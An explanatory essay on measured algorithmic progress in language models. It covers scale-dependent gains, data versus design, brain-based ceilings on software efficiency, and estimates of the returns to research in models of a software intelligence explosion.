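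Gundlach and colleagues then added a twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models, taken from other papers. At 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the budget Epoch AI's long-run trend gives for a notable model in 2025, the total gain over the LSTM was 21,400-fold. The Transformer, scaled up the way developers first did it, contributed 846-fold, and correcting the balance between model size and training data contributed nearly tenfold. All other changes combined contributed less than threefold.

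Much of the measured progress therefore came from using an old invention at larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes the same comparison with training compute held at 10^18 FLOP and finds a gain of only 155-fold from 2017 to 2025. At that rate, the compute needed would have halved about every 13 months instead of every 7. Forecasts about self-improving AI have to account for this, since the benefits of better methods may only appear in larger training runs.

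The Transformer is probably not the only innovation whose gain grows with scale. Forethought cites two studies that found the same pattern for mixture-of-experts models, with the gain reaching 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 in the other. According to Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the most useful innovations in DeepSeek-V3, including latent attention and mixture-of-experts layers, also work best at large scale. The model's final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Llama 3.1 405B.

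### Balancing model size and training data

A developer with a fixed computing budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most extra computing into model size. With ten times the budget, a developer following their rule would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text.

Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and training data should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each for a tenfold increase in computing. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how Chinchilla beat Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model trained with the same amount of computing but a quarter of the data. Later researchers traced the earlier mistake of favouring size over data partly to small test models and to parameter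 counts that left some out.

The gain from this correction also depends on scale. According to a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive from the two rules, switching from Kaplan's balance to Hoffmann's reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4 at 10^22 and 7.3 at 10^23. The mistake wasted little compute at the sizes where Kaplan and colleagues ran their experiments, which helps explain why it lasted two years.

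Developers can correct the balance between model size and training text only once. If Hoffmann and colleagues' formula is right, no other balance reaches a lower loss for the same training compute. Many developers now deliberately use a smaller model and far more text than the formula recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run after training.

### Extrapolating over five orders of magnitude

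The weakest part of the argument is how far it extrapolates. Gundlach and colleagues drew conclusions about training at 10^23 FLOP from models trained with at most about 10^18 FLOP, and their LSTMs used less than that. In the table above, every row after the first requires a larger LSTM run than any in the study.

Small errors in slope produce very large errors in the estimated total gain over such a distance. The first version of the paper put the gain between 2012 and 2023 at 6,930-fold, and a later revision lowered it to 3,360-fold. In that revision, Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in each direction while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounted for most of the progress throughout that range, so the study's explanation of the gain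 is much better supported than its estimate of the total.

The slope could also be wrong because nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale. When Gundlach and colleagues switched off dropout, a technique meant to keep older LSTMs from memorising small datasets, one LSTM's loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. Similar discoveries at larger scale might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers needed years to learn how to scale Transformers and never gave LSTMs comparable attention.

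The close match with Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold estimate offers little reassurance either. That estimate was also an extrapolation, and the experiments did not directly test better data.

### Was it mostly better data?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in his essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that improvements in data account for much of what people call algorithmic progress. He compares Llama 2 with Qwen3, a much stronger model that he considers almost identical in design and training set-up. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's developers used far more synthetic data (text written by other models), including mathematics, code and questions close to those in the tests. Millidge also points out that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data to AI companies, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

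He admits he has no detailed evidence, and proposes training old and new designs on old and new data to see whether design or data matters more. In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment of this kind in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years, and trained a model on each combination with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because loss on one kind of text would favour models trained on similar text.

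At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed 12.0-fold and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Multiplying these gives 44-fold, but changing both together reduced compute only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. Separate gains did not simply multiply in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments either.

The result strongly supports Millidge for small models trained on public text, but it may not hold for large ones. Patel and Han suggest that a small model needs carefully selected text, whereas a large one can also benefit from plenty of mediocre text. Forethought cites research that found this pattern, with filtering helping at low compute and doing harm at high compute. Better recipes also make large runs possible by keeping training stable, a benefit that hardly appears in small runs.

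This experiment and Gundlach and colleagues' study conflict less than the headlines suggest. Patel and Han began in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so they could not measure the change from the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a fixed type of web text. A forum comment, *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data*, points out that this measure would miss much of the benefit of better data, which appears mainly in what a model can do. Both explanations could be right, with gains coming from a change of design before 2019 and from better data afterwards.

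The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives another rough breakdown. It compares the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019, about $43,000, with the $73 cost of training Karpathy's nanochat. It divides the 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from data, 5-fold from better learning methods and 2.5-fold from faster execution. These figures are guesses by a writer who claims no experience of training language models, but they are close to Patel and Han's later measurements.

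Synthetic data and distillation could produce larger savings than better filtering, but neither experiment tested them. Both techniques make savings look larger than they are, because studies usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model they rely on, as the DistilBERT figure did. Epoch AI is not convinced that data explains all of the progress, since some studies that try to exclude models trained with these techniques still find very fast progress. It also notes that abilities improved over the year before its review without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that more easily than scale-dependent methods can.

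### One S-curve or a few large steps?

The evidence suggests that the training efficiency of language models has improved in a few large steps, with small gains between them. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction were both large steps. Reasoning models may be a third, since Epoch AI cites an estimate that they improved results on some tests by as much as using about ten times the pretraining compute would have. Most of the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

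Changes to the Transformer's basic components look like the flat part of an S-curve. Several years of these changes together cut the compute needed for training by only a factor of 1.33, and a modern Transformer's loss fell with added compute at almost the same rate as an older one's. These results cover only the components tested, on small models. A forecaster who looked only at those components would have missed the gains from mixture-of-experts layers, reasoning and better data.

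Scale dependence makes the curve harder to interpret, because efficiency can appear to grow exponentially without any new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in how much compute they use. Relative to an LSTM, their efficiency grows by 63% a year as compute budgets rise, but relative to an ordinary Transformer it stays constant at twofold. In an ordinary stack of S-curves, growth stops soon after new methods stop arriving. With scale-dependent gains, it could continue for years, then end when compute budgets stopped rising.

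*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates that only a factor of about 2.6 in the original 6,930-fold gain was independent of scale, or about 9% a year over 11 years. This understates what better methods achieved at a fixed scale because it excludes the Transformer, which was already six times as efficient in the smallest comparison.

The image-recognition record is easier to interpret because the target stayed at AlexNet's accuracy, so larger budgets could not have inflated the 44-fold gain. That gain came from a series of new designs, and progress looked more like several moderate steps. Hernandez and Brown found a similar pace when they set a higher target.

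Two or three large steps are too few to predict when the next will come. Forethought adds that some methods may show a benefit only in larger training runs, so a lack of recent discoveries in small experiments is weak evidence that few are left to find.

### What irreducible loss says about a ceiling

The limit in the scaling formulas is on loss. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, loss approaches 1.69 as parameters and data grow indefinitely. This constant is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with perfect knowledge of the language. At 1.69, a model would give the correct next token a typical probability of about 1 in 5.4, because writers often have several reasonable ways to continue a sentence.

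With size and data in the best balance, the formula gives the computing needed to reach a loss L:

FLOP = 5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5

Getting within 0.5 of the floor takes about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, getting within 0.25 takes 4 × 10^23, and getting within 0.125 takes 4 × 10^25. Each halving of the remaining distance takes about 90 times as much computing, so returns to computing diminish steeply.

The floor does not limit training efficiency. A method that halves the computing needed at every scale lowers the constant in the formula from 5.4 × 10^19 to 2.7 × 10^19 and leaves the floor at 1.69. Nothing in the formula prevents further halvings. A new design can also change the exponent, as the Transformer did, without changing how predictable the text is.

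It also does not set a ceiling on ability. Loss is an average over every token, including names and turns of phrase that no reader could guess. A small drop in the average could come from a large improvement on the few tokens that require difficult reasoning. Developers can also train a model on different text or reward it for correct answers, and neither has to reduce its loss on the original web pages.

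The floor is an extrapolation, with the same weakness as a ceiling fitted to the early part of an S-curve. Gundlach and colleagues list published estimates from 1.68 to 2.01 for different collections of text, and a reanalysis of Hoffmann and colleagues' data gives about 1.8. Ho and colleagues left the floor out of most of their models because their data were not enough to estimate it reliably, and found that including it made little difference to their estimate of the rate of progress.

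## Estimates of the final ceiling and of how fast returns fall

No scaling formula gives the minimum compute needed to train a capable model, so estimates must start elsewhere. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) starts from the human brain and estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, or a trillion-fold. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how AI might speed up its own development, describes the note as rough.

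How quickly researchers could approach such a ceiling depends on how steeply the returns to research fall, which economists summarise in a number called r.

### The brain comparison

The estimate takes five steps:

| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in a human lifetime of learning | 10^24 FLOP | Estimated brain speed × 30 years |
| Computing used to train GPT-6 | 10^29 FLOP | Assumption |
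| Gap between the two | 5 orders | Division |
| Room for improvement on the brain | 4 to 10 orders | A list of guesses |
| Total | 9 to 15 orders | Addition (the midpoint is 12) |

The lifetime figure is a brain speed of 10^15 FLOP/s multiplied by a billion seconds, or about 30 years. The 30 years is measured, but the speed is an estimate of how much computing would do the same work as a brain, since a brain does not multiply decimal numbers.

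Forethought reached 10^29 by assuming that training would grow as much between GPT-4 and GPT-6 as it had between GPT-2 and GPT-4. OpenAI has since released a GPT-6, but outsiders can't easily check the figure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) describes data on training compute since 2024 as scarce.

The assumption was probably too high for a model released in 2026. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the largest developer could carry out a training run of about 10^29 FLOP by the end of the decade. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate, a run of 10^29 FLOP in 2030 implies that the largest run of 2026 would use about 10^27 FLOP or less.

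Where developers publish enough detail to calculate the total, it is much smaller still. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, needed about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. But Nvidia's models are not the most capable, so this is a weak check on OpenAI's.

If the right figure for GPT-6 were 10^27, the gap to the brain would shrink from 5 orders of magnitude to 3, and the total would be 7 to 13 orders of magnitude. The gap also depends on Forethought's assumption that each FLOP in GPT-6 is as useful as one in a brain. If a model got less done per FLOP than a person, its software would have more room to improve.

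### Improving on the brain

The estimate of 4 to 10 further orders comes from Davidson and Houlden, who listed ways in which an AI system could learn more efficiently than a person does:

| Possible improvement | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| More data for a brain of this size | 10× to 100,000× |
| More of the learning time spent on relevant material | 3× to 10× |
| Better teaching material | 3× to 300× |
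| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3× to 100× |
| Combining and extending the traits that make some people cleverer | 3× to 10× |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3× to 30× |
| Faster communication between copies than human language allows | 3× to 10× |

Multiplying the low guesses gives about 7,000, or 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives 90 trillion, or 14 orders. Davidson and Houlden thought the high figure was extremely high and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered it to 10 orders, a 10,000-fold reduction based only on judgement. Their concern about overlap was reasonable, because when Gundlach and colleagues restored several old Transformer components at once, the combined effect was much smaller than the separate effects implied.

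The largest item is based on Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for language models. Davidson and Houlden count the brain's 10^14 synapses as parameters and each second of a 30-year education as one data point, which gives 10^9 data points. Under the formula, this is far too little data for so many parameters. They cite a calculation that a smaller model trained on more data could reach the same loss with 4.5 orders of magnitude less computing.

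Taken literally, the formula gives the brain a loss of about 2.9, which a well-balanced language model could reach with roughly 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP. Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2 small used more than half of that, and nobody thinks that doubling its training compute would produce the abilities of an educated adult. Davidson and Houlden themselves call the calculation a naive extrapolation and note that brains may follow a different rule.

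Their own range for the total, published in August 2025, is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. It starts from a system trained with 10^28 FLOP that can do all the research at an AI company. They put this system 2 to 6 orders behind the brain in training efficiency, to allow for uncertainty about both, and then add the same 4 to 10 orders. The March and August ranges are not independent, because they use the same brain estimate and the same list of guesses.

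Davidson and Houlden also point out that these gains would be far larger than any on record. The largest gain they cite for language models is two orders of magnitude in three years.

### Better models or cheaper ones

If the 12 orders of magnitude applied to the computing needed for a fixed capability, developers could eventually train GPT-6 with 10^17 FLOP, which a single B200 can perform in 44 seconds. At the top of the August range, the same training run would take less than a thousandth of a second.

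Davidson and Houlden are estimating how much more capable a model could become with the same training compute, not how far the compute needed to reach a given capability could fall. They think the limit on the second could be much nearer. A trillion-fold gain in effective compute would mean that a run of 10^29 FLOP produced a model as good as today's methods would produce with 10^41. Nobody can test how good that model would be, since predicting this requires extending today's scaling trends far beyond any existing model.

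Limits on chips are easier to calculate because they rest mostly on a physical law, and no comparable law sets a minimum for training. Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Forethought assumes about ten erasures per FLOP, which allows at most 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Current chips achieve about 10^13, which leaves room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement. That estimate depends on the assumed number of erasures, and reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might get around the limit.

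### What r measures

The returns to software research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, efficiency rises by only 41%.

When r is constant, efficiency is proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power r. Doubling efficiency therefore requires multiplying cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. A fixed number of human researchers would take longer for each doubling than for the previous one, whatever r is.

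This changes if AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the work gets done twice as fast. The time for each doubling, compared with the last, is then

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much effort as the one before, but there are twice as many researchers, so it takes 11% less time. At r = 0.8, it needs 2.38 times as much effort and takes 19% more time. After ten doublings, a doubling takes less than a third of the original time at r = 1.2 and almost six times as long at r = 0.8. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential.

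If r stayed at 1.2, doubling times would shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine times the length of the first. Efficiency can't become infinite, so some assumption must fail before then. It may be the assumption that better software helps research immediately, because developers may first have to train a new model with it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that such runaway growth requires the time for one trip round the feedback loop to fall rapidly towards zero.

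Doubling the number of AI researchers may also fail to double the pace of progress, because they may duplicate each other's work and have to share a fixed supply of chips for experiments. Davidson and Houlden allow for this with another parameter, p, which is the number of times the pace doubles when the number of researchers doubles. The exponent becomes p × (1/r − 1). Their median for p is 0.3, so each doubling takes only 3% less time than the last at r = 1.2, and only 5% more at r = 0.8.

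The value of p is poorly known. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data from four AI companies to estimate how well extra labour can replace computing in research. Its two models gave conflicting results.

### How a ceiling changes the path

As software approaches a ceiling, r has to fall to zero, because at the ceiling no amount of further research can improve the software. If r falls in a straight line from 1.2 to zero over 12 orders of magnitude, it loses 0.1 with each tenfold gain. It drops below 1 after 2 orders of magnitude, so progress stops accelerating with 10 still to go.

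Davidson and Houlden's model works this way. It subtracts the same amount from r every time software efficiency doubles, and chooses that amount so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. These are the approximate results with p at 0.3:

| Orders of magnitude gained | r | Time per doubling (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 8 |
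| 10 | 0.2 | 240 |

Progress returns to its starting pace after four orders of magnitude of improvement, a third of the way to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale. The result is an S-curve on that scale, with progress slower than at the start for most of its length. Even if p were 1, the time per doubling would fall by only about a third before it began to rise.

Progress can be very fast even if it accelerates only weakly, because it may start at a high pace. Based partly on interviews with AI researchers, Davidson and Houlden guess that software would improve about 8 times as fast as it does now once AI did all the research, with a range from 2 to 32 times. After running the model many times with different inputs, they estimate a roughly 60% chance that at least three years of recent AI progress would be compressed into one year, and a roughly 20% chance for ten years. The years of recent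 progress include gains from both software and computing, although the model holds computing fixed.

Davidson and Houlden chose the straight line for simplicity and say it could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might stay high until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling, or they might collapse much earlier if further progress required enormous experiments. They also cite Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software-driven acceleration would last for more than one order of magnitude.

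The guess about the ceiling also affects the starting value of r. Davidson and Houlden put r at 1.7 in 2025 and expected software to gain another 3 orders of magnitude by 2030. With a ceiling about 10 orders away, that gain would lower r to 1.2. If the ceiling were only 6 orders away, r would fall to about 0.85 and progress would slow from the start. If it were 20 orders away, r would stay above 1.4. The claim that progress will accelerate therefore depends partly on the guesses about the brain used to estimate the ceiling.

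### Measuring r

In principle, dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives an estimate of r. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* analyses the best data, which come from the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish's developers test every change and measure how much it improves play. Epoch AI converted those improvements into equivalent amounts of extra computing time and used the number of tests to measure research effort.

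The estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which is too close to 1 to rule out a value above 1. Epoch AI also estimated r for image recognition, linear programming, reinforcement learning and programs that solve logic puzzles. The median estimates were all above 1, though none was statistically significant. Each estimate used a single average growth rate for efficiency, and the number of people publishing papers as a measure of effort.

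Software research still appears to give better returns than most other research. For the whole US economy, Epoch AI cites an r of about 0.32 and got 0.25 when it repeated the analysis.

Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 started from Epoch AI's figure for image recognition and went through five adjustments:

| Reason for adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Starting value for image recognition | 1.4 |
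| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers keep improving models after pretraining | 4 |
| Computing for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would no longer get larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns will have worsened by 2030 | 1.2 |

The hardware adjustment uses two estimates of the doubling time for image-recognition efficiency, 9 months and 16 months. The 16-month estimate, from Hernandez and Brown, leaves out gains that appear only with larger budgets. The other adjustments are based mostly on judgement. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r and say their results are only as reliable as such inputs.

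*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a different method and gets a similar estimate, an r of 1.07 with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. It estimates that the computing power AI needs for a fixed task falls about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of research staff grows about 2.4-fold. It then divides the logarithm of the first factor by that of the second to get r.

It adds a second condition for acceleration, that AI must keep taking over research tasks quickly enough. If some tasks still needed people, a growing population of AI researchers would eventually have to wait for those people. Both conditions held in 49% of its simulations. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%, and its growth rate was by far the largest source of uncertainty.

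That uncertainty comes straight from the disagreement about yearly software progress. These values of r use the same growth in staff:

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.7 |
| 50-fold | 4.5 |

The top and bottom rows show the ends of Epoch AI's 80% range for software progress. The calculation counts only staff as research effort, so faster growth in computing for experiments would lower every figure. r is below 1 at the slowest plausible rate and above 1 at the fastest. Refining the theory can't settle whether r is above 1 without better data.

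### Scale-dependent gains and Davidson's reply

If some measured progress appears only because developers apply a method in larger training runs, then dividing past efficiency growth by past research effort overstates r for a future with a fixed stock of chips.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks its effect is small. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3-fold.

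For a fair comparison, the company should also use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain without extra compute is 2.5-fold. The bias is modest because training compute only tripled between the two models. A comparison across ten years, over which compute grew by many orders of magnitude, could be much further off.

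Davidson guesses that companies avoid most of the bias by comparing new methods with recent ones every few months. This is a reasonable defence of companies' internal figures but a weaker defence of estimates based on a long public record. The internal figures are mostly secret, and Davidson asks companies to publish them.

A modest bias can also change the conclusion when r is near 1. In Davidson's example, correcting the gain from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold lowers its logarithm by about a quarter. That would reduce an uncorrected r of 1.2 to 0.9, turning acceleration into deceleration. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 already includes a correction for fixed hardware, so reducing it by another quarter would correct for the same bias twice.

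### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the whole loop is today, before AI does all the research. They multiply three quantities: the return to research, the response of a model's capabilities to better algorithms, and the response of research effort to those capabilities. If the product is above 1, progress can keep accelerating without growth in staff or chips.

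They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so the return to research is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. Another tripling then requires three times as much research effort, so the loop can sustain itself only if those 7 points make AI research three times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

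Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of their own productivity that each point has added about 9% to research effort since coding agents appeared. Seven points would then nearly double research effort, but the loop needs it to triple, so the loop has about 60% of the required strength. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the loop has been getting stronger.

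A loop of this strength can still speed up progress while companies keep adding staff and chips. If its strength stayed at 0.6, software efficiency would grow 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as fast in the long run as it would from those additions alone. Growth would slow if the additions stopped.

Ramez Naam thinks the feedback loop is much weaker. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that it would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2. At that level, the feedback would raise long-run growth by at most a quarter.

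Naam credits Cunningham and colleagues' model for his chart of the loop, so the disagreement is probably more about the inputs than the theory. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that AI use brings sharply diminishing returns despite impressive usage figures, and that companies may need better AI just to keep up the present pace. He also acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

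OpenAI's figures support his point about inputs. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than before and software progress is not, the return to research is falling. Cunningham and colleagues left out the growth in compute for coding models because they don't know what share of total research spending it represents, and that share may still be small.

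### Do AI researchers change the slope?

Adding AI researchers speeds up progress along the existing curve of returns. They would change its slope only if they found better ideas than people do with the same effort, or found them where people have stopped looking. Every estimate of r so far is based mainly on data from human research.

There is good evidence that AI has increased the pace of AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI is speeding up the company's development work, although it can't yet design its own successor without people. METR later assessed Anthropic's progress in a report the company commissioned. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), METR estimated that a year's improvement in benchmark scores would previously have taken two years. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with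 substantial uncertainty.

On those figures, progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Naam's estimate of the loop implies a smaller speedup in the long run, and Cunningham and colleagues' estimate implies a larger one. The comparison is rough because benchmark scores also depend on training compute. Outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted what METR considered the most useful evidence.

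AI has done less well at finding new methods. In an October 2026 test by Epoch AI, two models achieved only 15% and 2% of the gain from a method that human researchers had devised. The NanoGPT agents showed a similar weakness, making most of their progress by combining and tuning published ideas. This can save a lot of time, but it uses up existing ideas faster than it adds new ones. Results from two models on one task are too little evidence to show that AI can't invent methods, particularly as newer models keep appearing.

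The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects friction to weaken the self-improvement loop. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that models will become central to AI development, but argues that adding agents and compute brings more loss and repetition. He predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. Like Naam's forecast, his could prove wrong if the next models are better at choosing which experiments to run.

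Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who helped write the economics paper, are less willing to predict a slowdown. In a note for METR, they list shortages of data, computing and experiments that could stop an acceleration, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

AI may also help most with the parts of software that have the least room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains in work where answers are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, than in designing new architectures, where each test may require an expensive training run. The result could be a period of faster progress that ends when the easily checked work, such as tuning kernels, nears its ceiling. AI would then have to improve the rest of the software for progress to continue.
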